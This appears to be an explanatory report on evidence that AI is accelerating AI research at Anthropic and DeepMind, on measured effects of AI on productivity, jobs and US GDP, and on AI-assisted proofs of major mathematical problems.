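In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

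Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to take a different position in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He was using the loose definition, AI that helps to build its successors. AI can help a great deal without speeding up progress if each advance takes more work than the last. The October report is stronger evidence about the pace of progress because it relies on a measured trend.

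Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR came to a different conclusion about Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on headcount, training compute and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. They then compared the slope of Anthropic's capability index from March 2024 to October 2025 with its slope since then.

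| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Another complication is that many of the tests are nearly saturated.

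Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. The unreleased internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR worked from Anthropic's records and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

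METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no compute or data bottleneck holding Anthropic back. That counts against the more pessimistic columns of the table on research labour, but only for now, because AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

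Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so the 80% figure is an informed judgement by people who have seen data that others can't examine.

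Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In a public document in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in a confidential version of the document and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

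### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that researchers would have to get ten times as much done to double today's pace of AI progress. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each provides half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments also need compute, and the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute (σ) is 1, researchers have to get nine times as much done to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. The estimate is slightly higher than nine because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

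Some informal reports from Anthropic staff match this. According to Cotra, employees put their gain from internal models at about 12 times. But other figures are much lower:

- Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder.
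- Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from the same increase in code that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Some colleagues disagree.
- In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate of four times for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the real number is a little lower.
- Technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed thought that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and would raise it 2.5-fold by March 2027.

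If we ignore the fact that easy ideas get used up, Cotra's steps worked in reverse imply that a 12-fold gain for researchers speeds up overall progress by 2.2 times, a fourfold gain by 1.5 times and a twofold gain by only 1.2 times. The gains reported in most of the surveys would therefore account for only part of the doubling. Researchers may have sped up a lot since the spring as the models improved, or something other than AI labour may have contributed more than METR thinks. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which makes the 12-fold figure the least reliable of these estimates.

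### One jump or a continuing acceleration

In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Progress in Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but it did by about the same factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's progress has sped up only once.

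This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's, and it would also account for the lower figure METR gets when it includes every developer. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that view. Google DeepMind's steady trend is another reason to doubt METR's view, since Google DeepMind's programmers also use AI for most of their code.

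A better training method raises the pace once, and the index then climbs along a steeper straight line. A feedback loop would make the line keep getting steeper, because each generation of models would speed up work on the next. Both nostalgebraist and METR describe roughly one doubling of pace so far, so scores from 2027 should be much more useful than those from 2026 for telling the two explanations apart.

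Even a real feedback loop may level off quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, accept in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AI research could in principle grow hyperbolically, but point out that friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve. They don't know when that would happen for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

The effect on economic growth also depends on what the loop improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are much more common in programming and model training than in management or nursing. AI research could speed up for years with little effect on GDP if the gains stay narrow. If they carry over to other work and the pace doubles permanently,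 the AI that the old trend implied for the end of 2036 would arrive at the end of 2031, giving firms five more years to use it within the decade.

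## What AI has done so far to work, firms and national output

Firms have had four years with chatbots and nearly two with AI agents. To make the economy larger, AI has to speed up tasks, the time saved has to raise what firms produce, and enough firms have to gain to noticeably raise national output. Researchers have tried to measure each step, and they find large gains on some tasks, small gains in most firms and hardly any in national statistics.

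### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. The researchers recruited 16 open-source developers, who chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

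The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown may not apply to other programmers, because the sample was small and people who already know a project well have the least to gain from AI help. The 39-point gap between the believed and actual effects matters more, because it casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

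In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
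| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

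If developers leave a few tasks out of a trial, it can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one 20-hour task that takes two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the measured saving is zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains. Task times were also hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR, whose *Progress Report* (2026) calls the old method unreliable, is redesigning the study.

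Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own judgement. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was finding a slowdown in its first trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

Bigger trials have found gains even with older tools. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a random selection of them access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 46%, and less experienced developers gained more. But developers can also complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

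### Trials in other jobs

The customer support study behind several of the growth forecasts covered 5,172 agents at a software company. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared agents who already had an AI assistant with those still waiting for it. The company didn't randomize who got the assistant first, so the evidence is a little weaker than a randomized trial's. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work.

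In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and reports. The half with access to ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% better. Chatbots help most with tasks like these, which took less than an hour and needed no knowledge of a particular company.

AI helps less when people lack the expertise to judge its output. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Harvard Business School researchers gave AI to 78 workers for tasks outside their own jobs. AI helped everyone about equally to come up with ideas, but when they carried out those ideas, workers whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts. Rinehart (2026) also warned in testimony to the US Senate that quality can fall when people rely too much on AI or use it for tasks it can't do well.

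### From a faster task to a more productive firm

A firm gains from a faster task only if the rest of its work can keep up. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a new feature, halving the coding time cuts the total by 15%. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, suggests this is one reason gains in experiments don't appear in aggregate statistics.

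Software firms already show the problem. CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically tests code changes before they go into the finished product, analysed 28 million test runs. It found that activity had risen by 59%, but the amount of code reaching the main version fell by 7% at the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Programmers were producing more code, but much of it was waiting for someone to fix or review it. The data don't measure the value of the released code, so a team that released less may still have released something better.

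### The share of firms and the share of work

Estimates of how many American firms use AI range from about a fifth to nearly four fifths. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% at the end of 2025, and a November 2026 paper by Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve puts it at about 20%. The Chinese financial outlet 金融界 reports that the Federal Reserve paper also cites other surveys with figures of 58 to 78% (*美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差*, 2026).

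The highest figure, from an Atlanta Fed survey, is the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI, according to TechInformed. The Census Bureau counts firms, so a bakery with five employees and a bank with 50,000 count equally. Suppose an economy has five firms with 500 employees each, all using AI, and 95 firms with ten employees each, 15 of which use it. Only 20% of the firms use AI, but 77% of employees work for one that does. Survey results also depend on how the question is worded and whether the person answering knows what colleagues are doing.

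How intensively firms use AI is more informative, and by that measure adoption is still limited. Carollo and colleagues report that over 40% of workers used AI at work in early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day. Most firms that use AI use it in a few departments, such as IT, marketing or finance. Use in research and development is still relatively low, although that is where AI could do most for long-run growth. METR reports that in software, where AI use is highest, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes on the code-hosting site GitHub in early 2026.

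Executives described much the same situation when central banks and universities asked nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of businesses used AI. But about 80% reported no effect on productivity so far, and executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, according to TBPN Digest (2026). They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years. That is just under 0.5% a year, far below what advocates of double-digit growth expect but well above Acemoglu's forecast.

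*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives, who believed AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' figures showed. They attributed the gains mainly to new products and higher demand, not to lower costs. The gap could mean that executives are too optimistic, as METR's developers were, or that better products take time to bring in revenue.

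Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that firms fall into three groups. Some have become less productive because they employ people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far. Most barely use it. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If that 10% produced a tenth of national output and became 5% more productive, while other firms' productivity stayed the same, productivity across the economy would rise by only 0.5%.

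### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

US surveys show that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, 55% of people in the United States used generative AI and 37% of workers used it at work, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026). The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey behind these figures, put use of the personal computer at about 20% three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981, and use of the internet at about 30% three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

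These figures count users, not hours of use. The comparison therefore shows that lack of access won't delay AI for as long as it delayed computers, but it can't show whether firms will reorganise any faster.

### Young workers and hiring

The clearest sign of AI's effect on the labour market is among early-career workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. After large language models appeared, employment in this group fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones, according to 金融界. Because the figure is relative, it could mean, for example, that employment fell by 8% in this group and grew by about 10% among the other workers.

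Slower hiring seems to explain most of the decline, since Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than laying them off. Entry-level jobs involve more of the simple, standard tasks that AI does well, while experienced staff know things about their firm that nobody has written down. A New York Fed survey found that firms were more likely to retrain workers whose jobs AI affects than to dismiss them.

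But young people also suffer most when firms stop hiring for reasons other than AI. Barr (2026) said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that US job creation had been near zero over 2025. Interest rates had also risen sharply in 2022 and 2023, as technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare workers within the same firm, which removes some of these effects. It can't remove all of them, because a firm that needs fewer programmers for any reason will usually stop recruiting graduates before it dismisses senior staff.

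Other researchers find almost no effect on earnings or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects larger than 1 to 2% on either. Chatbot users saved only about 3% of their working time. The study ended in 2024, before AI agents came into common use, so it is better evidence about the early effects of chatbots than about the effects of AI now.

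The studies conflict less than they seem to. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of all employment, a 16% drop in their number would remove about 0.3% of jobs, too few to show up in the unemployment rate. Carollo and colleagues think the effects on the labour market so far are small and somewhat mixed, and that most of the transition is still to come.

Some large technology companies have also attributed layoffs to AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that this was an excuse and that the companies had hired too many people during and after the pandemic. An executive at one of them told him the company was "right-sizing".

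### The boost from building data centres

Building data centres for AI can raise GDP long before anyone becomes more productive by using AI. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and spending on software, data centres, power and computing equipment contributed about 0.73 percentage points of that, according to the Turkish outlet Harici, which cited estimates by Federal Reserve economists. That spending includes ordinary office computers and software, so not all of it is for AI.

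Imports lower the figure. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a server made in Taiwan adds nothing to US output when an American company buys it. In that quarter, net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points from a contribution that would otherwise have been 1.18 points. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of all data centre spending goes to imported goods.

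Estimates that ignore imports can make the AI boom appear to account for nearly all US growth. Furman estimated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for about 90% of growth in the first half of 2025. Much of that money bought imported equipment. Without the boom, investors and builders might also have spent some of the rest on other projects.

Construction also adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. Suppose firms spend $400 billion on data centres in one year and $600 billion in the next, with half going on imports each year. In a $30 trillion economy, the extra $200 billion raises domestic output by $100 billion, or 0.33%. If firms spend $600 billion again in the third year, construction adds nothing to that year's growth. Carollo and colleagues expect spending linked to data centres to pass an annual rate of $880 billion by the end of 2027, so it will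 probably keep adding to growth for at least another year.

For now, the boom is also making some things more expensive. Prices for a group of consumer goods that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3% a year for three years. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that the construction boom was raising demand and inflation, and that AI might lower prices by raising productivity, but only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

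### What the productivity figures show

US labour productivity has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic. The newest figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
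| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but it covers a single quarter, in which output per hour rose by about 1.2%. The agency's first estimate, on 5 November, was an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A month later the agency raised it by 1.3 points, almost all because of better data on output. That revision is several times as large as most estimates of what AI adds to productivity in a year.

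Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that most of the pickup began before firms were using generative AI widely. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. But growth of 2.4% over the latest year is still very close to the average since the end of 2019, so the new data give little reason to change their conclusion.

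A second measure, utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP), looks much weaker. Output per hour can rise because people have more machines, because a business boom keeps everyone busy or because technology improves. Adjusted TFP is meant to isolate the effect of technology. As The Overshoot explains, economists at the San Francisco Fed subtract the effects of hours worked, capital, workers' skills and the business cycle. In the four quarters to March 2026, adjusted TFP rose by only 0.07%, while labour productivity rose by 2.5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026).

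The gap has two competing explanations. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* attributes the higher output per hour to firms investing more in better tools. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes it to the end of labour hoarding. During the pandemic, many firms kept workers they didn't need because they feared they couldn't replace them later. If a firm has 100 workers but only enough orders for 90, it can raise output by 11% without hiring when demand returns. Its productivity also rises by 11%, with no new technology.

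Luck also finds that capital grew more slowly in this period, which seems to contradict the San Francisco Fed. Both can be right if hours worked grew more slowly still, because there would then be more equipment for each hour of work. Hours rose by only 0.2% in the latest year. Comparing industries, Luck finds that labour hoarding helped to explain which ones became more productive, while none of six measures of AI use did so to a statistically significant degree.

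Other industry data are more favourable to AI. Since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and media companies, has grown much faster than usual and than in the rest of the economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The Kansas City Fed finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use AI more, but that this explains only a small share of the national pickup. A sector that makes up 5% of the economy adds only half a percentage point to national growth even if its own productivity growth rises by ten points.

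The comparison also needs to account for growth before AI. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that the trends in more and less exposed industries have stayed fairly consistent over time. Software firms, for example, were becoming more productive long before ChatGPT. A steadily widening gap between the two groups would be much better evidence of AI's effect than the existence of a gap.

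Some economists already see a change in the national data. Alex Imas, who had previously seen no gains from AI, wrote in March 2026 in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision was showing signs of them. Furman, more modestly, thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of the roughly 15% rise in output per hour since 2019. This is close to the 0.25 to 0.4% rise in total factor productivity (TFP) that Korinek and colleagues calculated from AI use. A gain that small, spread over several years, could easily be missed in utilization-adjusted TFP. Poleg, in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, finds no sustained acceleration in that series up to June 2026.

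### A $250 billion sector growing 2,600% a year

Anton Korinek and two kinds of statistic are behind the most extreme figure in this debate. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, he and his co-authors treat AI as an economy of its own and estimate its "AI GDP" in the United States at about $250 billion in 2025. They calculate that it grew by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality, according to Import AI, a newsletter written by Anthropic's Jack Clark. The result depends on how many adjustments they make:

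1. US spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, an increase of 143%.
2. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, so computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year.
3. Better algorithms get more out of each unit of computing. Including them raises growth in AI output to about 2,270% in 2025, or nearly 24-fold.

The last step is to look at how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen. If spending rises 2.4-fold in a year while quality-adjusted output rises 24-fold, the price of a given amount of AI output must have fallen by about 90%.

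AI hardly shows up in GDP, for several reasons. The AI sector is less than 1% of a $30 trillion economy. A law firm's AI subscription is an input, like the flour in a loaf of bread, so its benefit appears in GDP only if the firm produces more or better work. Statisticians also have no established way to measure how much better this year's AI is than last year's.

That last choice could matter a great deal because real GDP growth depends on how statisticians separate price changes from changes in quantity. The US method averages two growth calculations, one using the old year's prices and one using the new year's. If statisticians accepted the 24-fold increase and treated all $219 billion as final output, the calculation with old prices would add about 7 percentage points to growth in 2025, the one with new prices would add about 0.7, and the official average would add nearly 4.

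A figure like that would be misleading. It would be accurate only if an AI system that reaches last year's benchmark score at a tenth of the price were worth ten times as much per dollar to its users. Many people already had all the help with email that they wanted, and a firm may be unable to use 24 times as much AI output until it changes how it works. The 2,600% is therefore better understood as growth in what the AI sector can supply than in what the rest of the economy gains from it.

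Korinek and his co-authors propose a separate set of national accounts for AI, mainly to give governments an early warning. The proposal would leave GDP as it is. They worry that a finance ministry using only conventional data would be unprepared if AI began to replace workers on a large scale and tax revenue from wages fell.

### Why the data fit both a small effect and a large one

Suppose AI has raised US productivity by a total of 0.4% by the end of 2026. That total could then grow by 0.2 percentage points a year, or it could double every year.

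| End of | Total effect, adding 0.2 points a year | Total effect, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2026 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2027 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2029 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 2030 | 1.2% | 6.4% |

Up to 2026 the two paths never differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. In 2027 AI adds about 0.2 points to growth on the slower path and 0.4 on the faster one. National data could not distinguish the paths even then, because the gap is smaller than an ordinary data revision. The December revision alone raised productivity growth over the latest year by 0.3 points, from the 2.1% reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. The difference would be clear by 2029, when AI would add 0.2 points on the slower path and 1.6 on the faster one.

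AI could still have a large effect later despite weak figures today, and the productivity J-curve gives a reason to expect a delay. The San Francisco Fed notes that the mixed signals resemble those at the start of the 1990s productivity boom. This is a reason to keep watching the data, but it isn't evidence that a boom has begun.

Some measures should distinguish the paths sooner than GDP does. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI, and for lasting changes in employment among exposed workers. Daily use may change even earlier. About one worker in ten now uses AI every day. On the faster path, either that share would have to rise quickly or those workers would have to hand over much more of their work to AI.

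## Whether AI will speed up science and medicine

The most ambitious growth forecasts depend more on what AI discovers than on how many people use it at work. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that with AI's help, biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he hopes for ways to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and for the end of most cancers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the broader claim that technology as a whole will probably advance by a century in a decade.

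Both predictions start when AI reaches a certain level of capability, not today. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin once AI is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can run as millions of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade begins once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. If AI reached both thresholds in 2030, both predictions could come true with much of the progress arriving after 2036.

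### The reasoning behind a compressed century

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, the cognitive labour that AI can supply is growing more than 20-fold a year, while human research effort grows by a few per cent. They expect a century's progress in a decade even if AI doesn't speed up its own development, companies stop adding compute, and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

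A rough calculation shows why they are so confident. If human research effort would grow 4% a year without AI, it would grow 50-fold over a century. To make the same discoveries in a decade, researchers also have to work ten times as fast at every stage. If ten times the effort gives ten times the speed, effort has to grow 500-fold within the decade. If researchers duplicate each other's work, so that ten times the speed takes a hundred times the effort, it has to grow 5,000-fold. AI labour that starts level with human researchers and grows 20-fold a year would pass the 5,000-fold level in less than three years. The calculation allows for discoveries getting harder to find, because it includes the extra effort a century of ordinary progress would have needed.

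It assumes, however, that thinking is what research is short of. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, so experiments take time.
- Some fields lack data, and no amount of thought replaces it. Particle physicists, for instance, need bigger accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
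- Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow things down.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, for example by designing faster experiments. He thinks ideas are scarce because a small number of people, often the same ones repeatedly, make most of the major discoveries in biology, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR but didn't turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, because the experiments would still take time.

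### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, which needs no experiments. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, the first fairly famous problem resolved this way. In October the company released 706 significant results at once, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

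The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's AI proved in September that they do. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started, and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of words). GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

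OpenAI's researchers picked the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved one of similar importance. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. When nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the easier problem. They also used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

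The underlying strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution from infinitely many layers. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains that in each layer, large slow motions amplify small rapid ones until the small ones dominate. The pair could already produce infinite speeds this way, but only by pushing the fluid with an irregular outside force, and the AI systems found how to make that force smooth.

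Scientific American reported that this solved the official problem as written, but that many experts had imagined a fluid with no outside force, and nobody knew whether the method could work without one. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University removed the force in November, using AI heavily, as Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

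People had a much smaller part in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis held that even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) needs fewer, because its exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in October with 14 million tokens and no human input, and staff then worked with Claude on the write-up. OpenAI's agents had produced about 9,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes.

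OpenAI independently refuted the hypothesis the same month. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents that refutation and a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge chose the approach by analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude did much of the technical work towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem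 in the files was the Riemann hypothesis, then run several independently written proof checkers. Rubinstein separately had a second program examine all 1,484,729 statements and definitions that the proof depends on, and it found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Much of this speed comes from how easily computers can check proofs. Mathematicians have always had to recheck their work because one tiny mistake can ruin a proof, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. Reviewers needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. In 11 days, Claude, working largely on its own, turned a proof of the theorem into one that a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. With a checker like Lean, agents can make thousands of wrong attempts and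 lose only computing time. Developers can also train AI on the results. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

Understanding the proofs takes much longer. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The site that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts". Rubinstein and three AI systems produced a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof within two days, but the guide leaves thirteen assumptions unproved. Buckmaster apologised that one of his papers on fluids "can only be described as AI slop".

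The economic value of these results is also uncertain. The Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had already worked out many of its consequences. The new 3-SAT algorithm beats exponential time on large enough problems, but it may not be fast on problems of the size that firms have to solve. Williams raises the possibility that AI's ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can have original ideas, but Amodei's prediction also depends on a fast way to test ideas about the physical world.

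### Weather, proteins and robot laboratories

Some sciences come close to mathematics in this respect because they already have plenty of data. Google DeepMind's hurricane model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Its five-day forecasts of storm paths in the 2026 season, up to 6 September, were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Meteorologists have decades of records to train such models on, and they find out within days whether a forecast was right.

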